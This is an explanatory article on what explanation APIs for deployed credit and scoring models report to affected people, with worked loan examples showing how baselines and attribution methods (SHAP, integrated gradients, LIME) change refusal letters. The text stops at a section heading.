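# Explainability APIs for deployed AI models: what they can and cannot reveal to affected individuals

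## What does it mean to explain an automated decision?

Banks, employers, insurers and public offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance policy or a benefit. A model takes recorded facts about a person and returns a number, often an estimate of how likely that person is to repay a debt, have an accident or find work. Many of these models are too complicated to read directly, so software companies offer explanation APIs. An organisation sends a case to the API and gets back an explanation of the model's output for that case. The person affected usually sees a letter or a few lines on a screen instead of the API's response.

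*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) traces explanations of this sort to developers who needed to find faults in their own systems, and describes how regulators later adopted the idea to protect the public. An engineer can run the model again with other inputs, look at the training data and ask a colleague, but the affected person (the individual the decision is about) normally has only the decision and a letter.

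### From personal data to a letter

A lender wants to know something it cannot observe, namely whether this applicant will repay. It works instead from features, which are measured properties that tend to go with repayment, such as income or card debt. A model trained on past customers turns the features into an estimated probability, and the lender approves the loan if the estimate passes a threshold. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the condition for approval as

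p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the feature values the lender holds, p̂ for the model and τ for the threshold. The small marks matter. The tilde on x is there because the lender's record may differ from the truth: applicants make mistakes on forms, and lenders store inaccurate data. The hat on p is there because the model only estimates the probability. The threshold carries no mark because there is nothing to estimate. The lender picks it, and in doing so settles how many good customers it will turn away in order to avoid bad ones, which Freiesleben and colleagues regard as an ethical choice.

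Different parties control these steps. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both. When the two are separate, the provider shapes the model, while the deployer chooses the threshold, decides whether a member of staff reviews the case, and writes the letter. The affected person fills in a form and may be able to get an error corrected. Much of the data comes from elsewhere, and some of it is the output of another model. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, found that several commercial banks and new digital lenders base their scorecards largely on credit-bureau scores, despite concerns about the quality and completeness of the bureau's data.

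Deployers often buy AI systems from outside suppliers. In a 2026 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24 per cent of firms said they had deep knowledge of those systems, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances (凤凰网, 2026, *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权*). The sample was small, about 100 firms reporting on themselves, and the figures cover AI across finance, not lending in particular. Still, they suggest that a firm that sends a refusal letter may not know enough about the model behind it to vouch for it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) explains that when several companies share the work, technical problems,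 poor communication and trade secrecy can each keep one company from knowing what happens in another's part.

Human review adds a further step. A reviewer can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one, as Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out, so an accurate account of the model may still leave the decision unexplained. The UK data protection regulator expects deployers to cover this gap. Where a person has had a meaningful part in the decision, ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* asks the organisation to make clear how and why that person reached the judgement with the AI's output in hand. (The ICO has this guidance under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent in June 2025.)

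### A loan application in numbers

Take an invented lender that scores its applicants with one line of arithmetic:

Score = 500 + 40 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 2 × percentage of credit limit used + 5 × years of credit history

A lender requires a score of 560 points to approve an application. An applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, uses 60 per cent of the available credit limit and has two years of credit history. From a starting score of 500, income adds 120 points, credit use subtracts 120 and credit history adds 10. The final score is 510, which is 50 points too low, so the lender refuses. The score is not a probability, but the lender uses it the same way, treating a higher score as safer and comparing it with a cut-off.

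Real models are rarely this simple. The German credit bureau SCHUFA comes fairly close with its new score, which runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. According to PwC Legal, the old score drew on about 250 data points, while the new one gives a person 264 points for having no payment disruptions. SCHUFA promises that people will be able to calculate the score themselves from their own data. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, about 25 per cent of its industry-score customers use the new score, and the bureau expects about half to do so by the end of 2026. A bank also combines the score with other information, so a person who can calculate their SCHUFA score exactly still cannot work out the bank's decision.

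Lenders' scorecards are usually a little more elaborate than the invented one, because they sort each factor into bands and give each band its own value. They share its main convenience, though: a given fact counts the same for everybody. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of someone using 85 percent of their credit. A conventional scorecard assigns that figure the same value whether the person has a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments. Gradient-boosted trees, a common kind of model that adds together many small decision trees, can treat the two cases differently. This may well improve predictions, but it also means nobody can look up a fixed "minus 2 per percentage point", because the effect of card use depends on the rest of the file.

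### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output for one input, and a whole-model (or global) explanation concerns how the model behaves in general. The difference hardly matters for the invented formula, because the formula itself explains the whole model and putting in the applicant's numbers gives the local explanation. In a complicated model, the two explanations can differ. In an example of Górski's, income might carry half the weight across all applicants while credit history decides a particular case. That applicant would learn something true about the lender from the whole-model explanation, but could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the refusal.

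An inherently interpretable model, like the invented formula, is simple enough that its own workings explain its output. For more opaque models, engineers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method computes an account after the model has produced its output. LIME, a widely used method, builds a simpler model that imitates the complicated one and uses that model to explain the output. Models labelled "interpretable" can still be hard to understand. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, note that even a simple kind of decision tree becomes unreadable once it has enough branches. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat inherent interpretability as a claim to verify before anyone trusts it. They give the example of attention, a component of language-processing models that researchers had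 thought showed the model's reasoning directly, until later experiments cast doubt on this. Interpretability also depends on the reader. Górski counts logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, as interpretable by people with some training.

An explanation can take several forms. A feature attribution gives a number for how much each factor moved the output. These numbers are easy to calculate for the invented formula, but the right way to calculate them is contested for most real models. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as an income 5,000 dollars higher. An explanation by similar cases describes a comparable person in the past data. For example, Binns and colleagues showed people an imaginary driver, Sarah, whose insurer justified her premium by describing Claire, a customer of similar age and habits who had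 an accident the following year. A general description of the procedure covers what data the organisation uses, who built the system and how to ask for a review, but doesn't explain the individual result. Written reasons give the grounds for a decision in ordinary sentences, and may come from a member of staff, a template that turns attributions into phrases, or a language model.

### What "why was I refused?" can mean

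A person who asks for an explanation may want to know what the model computed. For the invented applicant, the complete answer is that they scored 510 points, below the required 560, and lost 120 points because of their card use.

But a person may also ask whether the data and the rule were right. Suppose the applicant really uses 30 per cent of the credit limit, and the lender's figure of 60 is out of date. The correct score is then 570, and the applicant should get the loan. An explanation that attributes the loss of 120 points to card use would still describe the calculation accurately. The applicant may also ask why the rule takes off two points for each percentage point, and why approval starts at 560. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues draw the legal distinction between explaining a decision, which means identifying the main factors that led to it, and justifying it, which means showing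 that it was right and just. Górski compares this to a court, where people expect a judge to argue from the facts and the law, not to hand over a record of firing neurons.

A decision can be "right" in more than one sense, even on the lender's own terms. If the applicant would have repaid, the refusal was a mistake given the lender's aim of lending to people who repay. It may still have been correct under the lender's rule, if accurate data and a perfect estimate of the odds would have left the applicant below the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish these senses because they call for different evidence. A wrong entry in the file bears on whether the lender followed its own rule, while proof that this person would repay overrides the estimate.

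SCHUFA has made its scoring formula public, but some people still dispute whether their scores are justified. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose rating fell under the new score although their finances had not changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Because these are complaints rather than survey results, they don't show how common this view is, but they do show that someone can have access to the points table and still feel that they haven't been told why.

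A person who asks for an explanation may want to know what to do next. If the decision seems sound, the useful answer is recourse, meaning a change the person can actually make that would obtain a favourable decision. Górski gives the example of an applicant whose age counts against them, who cannot become younger but might cancel some credit cards. If the decision seems wrong, the person needs evidence of the error and someone to send it to, rather than advice on improving their finances. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, because both sides accept the model's decision, and contesting as adversarial, because the organisation may have reason to hide its errors. The extent of the organisation's legal duty to help varies by country.

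An explanation API works from a model and an input. It can report on the computation and search for changes that would alter the output, though the person may not be able to make those changes. Nothing in the model shows whether the 60 per cent is true, or whether 560 is a fair threshold. There is some evidence that lay people care about what lies outside the model. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people recruited at a job agency and in a block of flats occupied mainly by retirees questioned a researcher about a system that either predicted employment or monitored health. Participants who thought the risks were low asked how the system worked, while those who thought the risks were high asked what the organisation intended by using it. They were judging whether to adopt a system, not responding to a refusal, so the result applies only loosely to refused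 applicants.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Suppose the invented lender's letter gives too short a time in the current job as the reason. Many applicants would believe it, since lenders do care about steady employment, but the formula contains no such factor. So the letter is persuasive but not faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did for that input. Persuasiveness, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

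Reading an explanation does not reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Testing whether people make better decisions with explanations than without does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

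Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suspect that the field is shifting towards persuasion. They cite a 2017 review of several hundred papers, which found that work on transparency had levelled off or declined while work on increasing users' trust and convincing them had grown sharply. The review is old, and research on trust is not necessarily about manipulation. But deployers do have an incentive to persuade, because they benefit when people accept an explanation, whether or not it is accurate.

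Post-hoc explanations probably cannot be perfectly faithful, because an explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what a complicated model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, and even particular cases, instead of simply passing or failing it. Six years later, researchers still have no agreed way to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes a range of indirect tests, each of which rests on its own assumptions, and their results can differ between tasks and models. When a provider advertises faithful explanations, it can at best mean that they passed one of these tests.

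## What does an explanation API return, and who can use it?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs an explanation API called SageMaker Clarify. A deployer hosts its model on AWS's servers, and its software sends cases to the model at an address called an endpoint. Clarify can attach an explanation to each output. Google has a comparable service, Vertex Explainable AI, and Microsoft has a dashboard with some of the same functions. Both Amazon's and Google's services still work, but Amazon has closed Clarify to new customers and Google will shut its service down in March 2027.

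### One request to SageMaker Clarify

In AWS's *Code examples*, a developer sets up an endpoint for a model with four numerical features and sends it the record 1,2,3,4. AWS doesn't give the four numbers a meaning. In a lender's system they might be income, card use, years of credit history and existing debt. The endpoint replies in JSON, a text format that software can read easily, with these contents (figures rounded):

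| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | 1.0 | Version of the response format |
| `predictions` | 0.00064 | The model's output for this record |
| `kernel_shap` | −0.0043, −0.0054, +0.0079, −0.0026 | One attribution per feature, in the order sent |

The third feature raised the output and the other three lowered it. Kernel SHAP is a method of estimating Shapley values, which divide an outcome among contributors by averaging each one's added effect over all orders of joining. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for this record and the output for a reference record, the baseline. Here they sum to about −0.0044, so the baseline's output must have been about 0.0050. A developer has to work that out, because the response contains neither the baseline nor its output. (The figures seem to be there mainly to illustrate the format. In AWS's next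 example the same record gets an output of 0.638.)

AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*, which defines the fields, describes an attribution as a list of probability values. This is misleading, because three of the four attributions in the example are negative and probabilities cannot be negative. The response includes the features' names only if the deployer supplied them in the configuration. Otherwise, staff have to know that the second number means card use. Explanations of text are easier to follow, because Clarify returns each word next to its attribution. In AWS's example sentence, "This is a good product", the word "good" has the largest attribution, 0.125.

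### What the deployer decides in advance

The deployer chooses which records get an explanation. According to AWS's *ClarifyExplainerConfig*, Clarify explains every record by default, but the deployer can use the `EnableExplanations` setting to turn explanations off or make them depend on the model's output. Under one sample rule in AWS's *The EnableExplanations expression*, Clarify explains a record only if the probability is above 0.5. The software that sends a record can also override the rule for that request.

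In AWS's second example call, the rule allows an explanation only if the model's output is above 0.8. The record gets 0.638, so the response contains a prediction and an empty explanations field. If the output were an estimated chance of repayment, this rule would produce explanations for the applicants the model rated safest and none for those it rated riskiest. A lender could just as easily write the opposite rule. It could also get a skipped explanation later by resending the record, if it had kept the record and was still running the same model.

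The deployer also supplies the baseline, either in the configuration or as a separate file. Clarify builds artificial records that mix the applicant's values with the baseline's, and runs the model on them. According to AWS's *ClarifyShapBaselineConfig*, a larger baseline means more artificial records, which affects how long the deployer waits for an answer. If the deployer provides no baseline, Clarify calculates one from the input dataset, according to AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*. This presumably happens in batch jobs, because a live request contains no dataset.

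AWS uses a baseline of four zeros in its example and warns that this is only for demonstration. The earlier example of an invented lender shows why. The refused applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, uses 60 per cent of the credit limit and has two years of credit history. Suppose the average applicant earns 3,500 euros a month, uses 30 per cent of the limit and has eight years of history.

| | Baseline of zeros | Baseline of the average applicant |
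|---|---|---|
| Baseline's score | 500 | 620 |
| Income | +120 | −20 |
| Card use | −120 | −60 |
| Credit history | +10 | −30 |
| Applicant's score | 510 | 510 |

Both columns are correct. The first compares the applicant with someone who has no income, no card debt and no credit history, and the second with an ordinary customer. But a lender's letter listing every factor with a negative attribution would give one reason under the first baseline and three under the second. The applicant's income would count in their favor under the first and against them under the second.

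AWS generally suggests an average case as the baseline, but it also describes a more targeted choice. A college could compare a rejected applicant with others from a similar demographic background by giving the baseline the applicant's own values for demographic attributes and for anything nobody can act on, so that the explanation focuses on the remaining features. However, Clarify represents a missing feature by substituting the baseline's value, so a feature with the same value in the baseline and the applicant's record gets an attribution of zero. If a lender put the applicant's own age in the baseline, age would get an attribution of zero even if the model relied on it heavily, and anyone who saw only the attributions could conclude that the model ignored age.

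### Google's Vertex Explainable AI

A deployer using Google's service sends an `explain` request instead of a `predict` request, or selects the equivalent option for a batch of cases, as Google Cloud describes. The response contains the predictions, the explanations and the identifier of the model that produced them, according to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the request. The caller can change the baseline in each request, but not the attribution method. Google returns more for an engineer to check than Amazon does. Deno's *GoogleCloudAiplatformV1Attribution*, a programmers' reference to Google's API, lists fields for the baseline's output, the actual case's output and the approximation error in the attributions.

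Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes three attribution methods:

| Method | What it does | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley | Estimates Shapley values from a sample of the possible orders of joining | Any model, including collections of decision trees |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the actual case | Neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with the input |
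| XRAI | Uses integrated gradients to find the regions of an image that mattered most | Models that take images |

A lender with gradient-boosted trees would use sampled Shapley. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* describes separate explanation functions in BigQuery ML, Google's database product, which offer an exact calculation for trees called Tree SHAP and a faster approximation. So an applicant scored by the same model could receive somewhat different attributions depending on which Google product the lender used.

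The service can also return similar cases, usually from the training data. Google Cloud gives the example of a model that mistook a bird for a plane. The most similar training images were all dark silhouettes of planes, so the developers knew they needed more silhouettes of birds. An insurer could in principle use the same search to show a driver a comparable customer. In practice, many insurers couldn't use it, because it requires a model built in TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, that can supply an internal numerical summary of each case. Google does not support decision trees for this feature. The similar cases would also be other customers' files, which an insurer could hardly send out unedited. The insurer could also influence which cases appeared, because Google Cloud lets the caller allow or exclude them by tag.

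### Microsoft's dashboard

Microsoft's current equivalent is the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning, its service for building and running models. The dashboard is more of an inspection tool than an API that returns an explanation with each decision. A data scientist generates it for a registered model and then opens it from the organisation's model registry, as described in Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio*. Besides attributions, it offers error analysis, counterfactual analysis and causal inference.

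For tabular data, the kind lenders mostly use, the dashboard explains the deployer's model indirectly. Microsoft describes a method that trains a second model, a set of decision trees built with the LightGBM software package, to imitate the first as closely as possible, and then computes SHAP attributions for the imitation. Where the two models disagree, an attribution that is correct for the imitation can be wrong for the model that refused the applicant. Microsoft gives "why was a customer's loan application approved or rejected?" as an example of a question the tool can help answer. For an individual refusal, it would be sensible to check first that the imitation also refuses that applicant.

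An older Microsoft toolkit was closer to Clarify. Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* describes a "scoring explainer" that a deployer could run alongside a live model. It was part of version 1 of the Azure Machine Learning development kit, which Microsoft stopped supporting on 30 June 2026, according to *Azure ML*, a notice from Board, a software company that had built on it. Microsoft had already retired the explanation charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio, according to a Microsoft moderator who answered Smith's (2025) forum question, *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*. The moderator said users should move to the dashboard.

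### Limits the vendors state

Google Cloud warns in *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* that a deployer cannot tell from attributions alone whether its model is fair, unbiased or of sound quality. Attributions also don't reveal relationships in the world. A large negative attribution for card use shows only that the model used this feature, not whether people who use more of their credit limit are actually less likely to repay. Google Cloud adds that attributions don't always make clear whether a fault lies in the model or in its training data, and that they are open to the same kinds of deliberate manipulation as a complex model's outputs.

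Attributions can also change while the model and the applicant stay the same. Google Cloud cautions that a different baseline might change them significantly, and that they could change "dramatically" when a deployer raises the precision of the approximation. Low precision is more worrying for a refused applicant. Attributions can reasonably differ between baselines, because each baseline makes a different comparison. But if more computation changes the attributions for the same baseline, the earlier ones were poor estimates, and a lender may already have put them in a letter.

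Microsoft and Amazon emphasize the uses of explanations more. Microsoft recommends them for finding possible sources of unfairness and completing regulatory audits, and AWS's *Model Explainability* also lists auditing and regulatory requirements among their uses. This is compatible with Google's warning if deployers use attributions to find problems. A large attribution for a sensitive feature is a good reason to investigate, but a small one does not rule out a problem, because the model may be relying on a related feature such as postcode, or the baseline may have hidden the effect.

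Microsoft also suggests using local explanations to build users' trust in a model's decisions, which they can do without being faithful.

### Who can use these tools

AWS describes Clarify's users as "ML modelers and developers and other internal stakeholders", who want to understand a model before deployment and debug its predictions afterwards. AWS also says transparency matters to consumers and regulators, because they need to trust predictions to accept decisions based on them, and it lists a loan rejection among the things someone might want explained. But the person using Clarify is still an employee of the deployer. In AWS's *Credit risk prediction and explainability with Amazon SageMaker*, a sample project based on German credit data, the developer computes attributions for the whole training and test sets, which is what an engineer checking a model would want.

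Google writes for "anyone who builds or uses ML", and its main advice on attributions concerns debugging models and removing features that contribute little. Microsoft announced its dashboard in *Public preview* (2022) as a help to developers and data scientists. It also announced the Responsible AI scorecard, a separate summary for technical and non-technical audiences. This scorecard summarises a model's overall performance and is unrelated to credit scorecards, so a bank customer who received one would not learn why the bank had refused them.

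An affected person cannot call any of these services directly. Google's customers must authenticate, and the sample requests in Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting* include an access token for the customer's project. A Clarify request goes to an endpoint in the deployer's AWS account, and Microsoft's dashboard is in the deployer's workspace. Some restriction is necessary, since an open endpoint would let strangers submit other people's data or copy the model by querying it repeatedly. A deployer could still build a web page that sends an affected person's own case to the API and displays the result, but the deployer would control the baseline, the features shown and the number of queries allowed.

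### From the response to the letter

Suppose the invented lender uses the average applicant as its baseline. Its software takes the two most negative attributions and prints two reasons in the refusal letter: high use of available credit, and short credit history. Both reasons are faithful to the formula. The applicant nevertheless misses a good deal that the lender has in its systems:

- The recorded values, including card use of 60 per cent. This is probably the most damaging omission, because the applicant may be the only person who would notice if that figure were out of date.
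- The score of 510 and the required 560. The API never had the second figure, because the lender applies its threshold after the model has run.
- The size of each attribution. Card use cost 60 points and credit history 30, but the letter gives them equal prominence.
- The attribution for income, which came third. With another baseline the letter would also have left out whatever counted in the applicant's favour.
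- The baseline itself. "Short" credit history means short compared with somebody, and the applicant doesn't know whom.
- The method, its approximation error and the version of the model, all of which an expert would need in order to repeat the calculation.

Someone at the lender, not the API, chooses the words that explain an attribution to the applicant. An attribution of −60 for card use means that the applicant's figure lowered the score relative to the baseline, and the lender has expressed this as "high use of available credit". That wording is safe with the invented formula, because more card use always lowers the score. In a model where the effect of one feature depends on the others, unusually low card use might also lower the score for some applicants, and the fixed phrase would then wrongly suggest that they should use less credit.

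Sending the raw response instead would not help much, because most people could not use four unnamed decimals and even an engineer would struggle without the baseline. A useful letter would need a selection from the API's output, along with the recorded values and the threshold from the lender's own systems. The lender already has all of this, so the API does not prevent it from writing such a letter.

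### Product changes in 2026

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, and AWS's *Clarify availability change* promises further work on security and availability but no new features. AWS recommends replacing it with SHAP, the open-source library that Clarify's explanations are built on, and a set of open-source reference solutions that customers run in their own AWS accounts. One of these solutions includes a notebook (a document that combines code with its output) for explaining individual predictions and logging the results. AWS also points customers to its evaluation service for language models, but says this does not replace explanations for models that work on tabular data.

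Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut down its APIs on 16 March 2027. It suggests SHAP and LIME, another open-source tool, as alternatives. On 22 April 2026, Google made Vertex AI part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The table of old and new product names in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* has no entry for Explainable AI, but Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* now describes the features under the new platform's name. They appear to be the same features with the same shutdown date, so the move does not suggest that Google will keep them running longer. BigQuery ML's own explanation functions are not on the shutdown list.

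Neither Amazon nor Google gives a reason in its notice. Deployers will have to do more of the work in their own code. The calculation need not get worse, since Clarify itself uses SHAP, and a deployer that runs SHAP directly can adapt it more freely. But a regulator or court expert who wants to know how a lender produced its explanations will more often have to read the lender's code. Previously, a vendor's documentation would have described at least the format and default settings.

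Old explanations may disappear as well. Clarify's batch jobs save each person's attributions in a file in the deployer's storage. AWS advises departing customers to keep these files if they need them for compliance, audits or historical reference, and otherwise to delete them. If a person challenges a refusal a year later, the lender may no longer have the attributions behind its letter. It can recalculate them only if it has kept the model, the baseline and the applicant's data.

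## How is each factor's contribution to a decision calculated?

Amazon and Google both point customers of their explanation services towards SHAP, which calculates feature attributions as Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley published the rule for calculating these values in 1953, as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the features as the players and the model's output as the proceeds.

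### The Shapley formula

As a formula, the average of what each player adds over all orders of joining is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, such as card use, in the units of the model's output.
- n is the number of features.
- S is a set of other features, possibly empty, and |S| is how many features it contains. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every such set.
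- v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the output when feature i has joined them. The difference is what i adds.
- The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by all those below it, so 3! is 6 (and 0! is 1 by convention). The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one feature and 1/3 when it contains two.

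Most models can't calculate a score if a feature such as income is left blank. To find v(S), SHAP therefore "removes" the features outside S by replacing their values with the baseline's, as Clarify does, and runs the model. If the baseline consists of many people, SHAP does this with each person's values and averages the outputs. An older approach trained a new model for every possible set of features, so its results would depend on models the lender never used.

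In the invented lender's formula, the order in which features join doesn't matter, because each adds its points regardless of the others. Suppose the lender now takes off another 30 points from anyone who uses more than half of their credit limit and has less than three years of credit history. The refused applicant, who uses 60 per cent of the limit and has two years of history, loses those 30 points, while an average applicant does not. Whichever of the two features joins second gets the whole penalty, because the penalty appears only once both have joined. Averaging over the orders therefore assigns 15 points to each. This equal split can distort a refusal letter that has room for only a few reasons.

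Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The contributions and the baseline's output add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before. This result is a large part of why SHAP is popular. But it holds for a given v, and v depends on how the method fills in the missing values. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) calculated several Shapley-based methods exactly and still got very different attributions for the same input.

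### Approximating the calculation

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate. Three features make eight sets, but twenty make more than a million, and with a baseline of 100 people the model would have to run over 100 million times to explain one refusal. Grouping the features reduces this number. Sudjianto and Burakov sorted a simulated credit file into six blocks, which left only 64 combinations for each person in the baseline, few enough for an exact calculation. They put card balance, credit limit and percentage used in one block, because changing one without the others would create an impossible record. However, grouping affects the result, because a block's contribution generally differs from the sum of the contributions its fields would get separately.

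Sampling is the more general solution. The software starts from a baseline record and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in a random order, recording how much the output changes each time. It repeats this with other random orders and averages the changes for each feature.

Kernel SHAP, the method behind Amazon's Clarify, gets its estimates from a regression instead. It selects sets of features, runs the model for each set as described above, and fits a straight-line formula that predicts the output from which features were present. The fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. This works only if the regression gives some sets much more weight than others. With ten features, a set containing one feature gets 70 times the weight of a set containing five. The smallest and largest sets get the most weight because, roughly speaking, a single feature's effect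 is easiest to see when almost none or almost all of the other features are present.

Even the approximation takes a lot of computing. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 1,500 sets and 40 baseline records for a model with twelve features, so the model had to score about 60,000 artificial records for each person. Each explanation took roughly two and a half seconds. That is manageable for a refusal letter, but a lender with many thousands of applications has a reason to use fewer samples.

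### Integrated gradients and LIME

Integrated gradients divides up the same difference, between the output for the person and the output for the baseline, but follows a continuous path between them. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the contribution of feature i as

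(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model, x is the person's record, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the person. In practice, the software does the following:

1. It draws a straight line from the baseline record to the person's record and picks points along it. Halfway between incomes of 3,500 and 3,000 euros, for instance, the income is 3,250, and every other feature is also halfway.
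2. At each point, it calculates the gradient for each feature.
3. It averages each feature's gradients over the whole line.
4. It multiplies each average by the difference between the person's value and the baseline's value.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the exact answer. They advise developers to check that the contributions add up to the difference in output, and to use more points if they don't.

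Calculating the gradient only at the person's own record is simpler, but it can miss a feature completely. Suppose a model's score rises with income up to 4,000 euros and stays flat above that. For someone who earns 5,000 euros, the gradient for income is zero because a slightly different income wouldn't change the score, even though income may be the main reason this person scores better than the baseline. Calculating gradients along the whole line from the baseline to the person's record includes the range where income does affect the score.

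For the invented lender's formula, integrated gradients and Shapley values give identical answers, but they can differ when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a lender scores couples by the lower of their two incomes, the partners earn 1,000 and 3,000 euros, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the partner who earns 1,000, because only the lower income affects the score along the line from the baseline to the actual incomes. Shapley values attribute half to each partner, because adding either income alone leaves the score at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

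LIME instead creates many slightly altered versions of the person's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple straight-line formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee describe the settings for closeness and simplicity as heuristic, and with the usual settings the contributions need not add up to the model's output. The meaning of a coefficient also depends on the settings. By default, LIME sorts each numerical feature into four bands and describes the effect of being in a particular band. When Patel turned this off, the coefficients described how steeply the output changes near the person's record, rather than a share of the gap between the person and a baseline.

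### Two baselines, two letters

Lundberg and Lee show that, for a formula like the invented lender's, a factor's Shapley value is its points per unit multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's average. Income counts for 40 points per thousand euros, so an applicant who earns 500 euros less than the baseline's average gets −20 points for income.

The average applicant in the earlier comparison used 30 per cent of their credit limit. The lender might update its figures a year later and find that the average has risen to 40 per cent. Or it might compare the refused applicant, who scored 510, with someone exactly at the threshold of 560 instead of with the average applicant.

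| | Average applicant | Applicant at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 3,500 euros | 2,750 euros |
| Card use | 40 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Credit history | 8 years | 2 years |
| Baseline's score | 600 | 560 |
| Contribution of income | −20 | +10 |
| Contribution of card use | −40 | −60 |
| Contribution of credit history | −30 | 0 |
| Total difference | −90 | −50 |

As with the baseline of zeros earlier, both calculations are correct but lead to different letters. Comparison with the average applicant again gives three reasons. Comparison with the applicant at the threshold gives only card use as a reason, and the letter could truthfully add that income helped. The annual update changed the contribution of card use from −60 to −40 because other people had started borrowing more, even though the applicant and the formula had stayed the same.

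The contributions also depend on which person at the threshold we compare the applicant with. A person with an income of 3,500 euros a month, 40 per cent card use and no credit history also scores exactly 560. Compared with that person, the refused applicant's two years of credit history contribute +10, while income contributes −20 and card use −40.

Some kinds of data have an obvious neutral baseline. For models that recognise objects, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image because it contains no objects, although Google Cloud suggests that using both a black and a white image can improve the results. Lending has no equivalent of a black image. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) tested possible baselines on a neural network. The network gave the average applicant a 59 per cent probability of being a bad risk, and a new applicant with no credit history a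 probability close to 100 per cent. An applicant with a probability of exactly 50 per cent was neutral in terms of the network's output, but had 16 years of credit history and one past delinquency, a profile with no special meaning to a lender.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) lists further options, including the median of the successful applicants, the nearest point at which the refused applicant would have succeeded, and the nearest such point if only some features can change. The method works with any of them, so the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

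Real lending data show a smaller version of the same effect. Merrick and Taly trained a model on loans from Lending Club, an online lender, and examined its refusal of a borrower with a high income. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the estimated risk of default. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, these factors contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. Changing the baseline would therefore have kept the main reason for refusal but added three others.

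### Factors that go together

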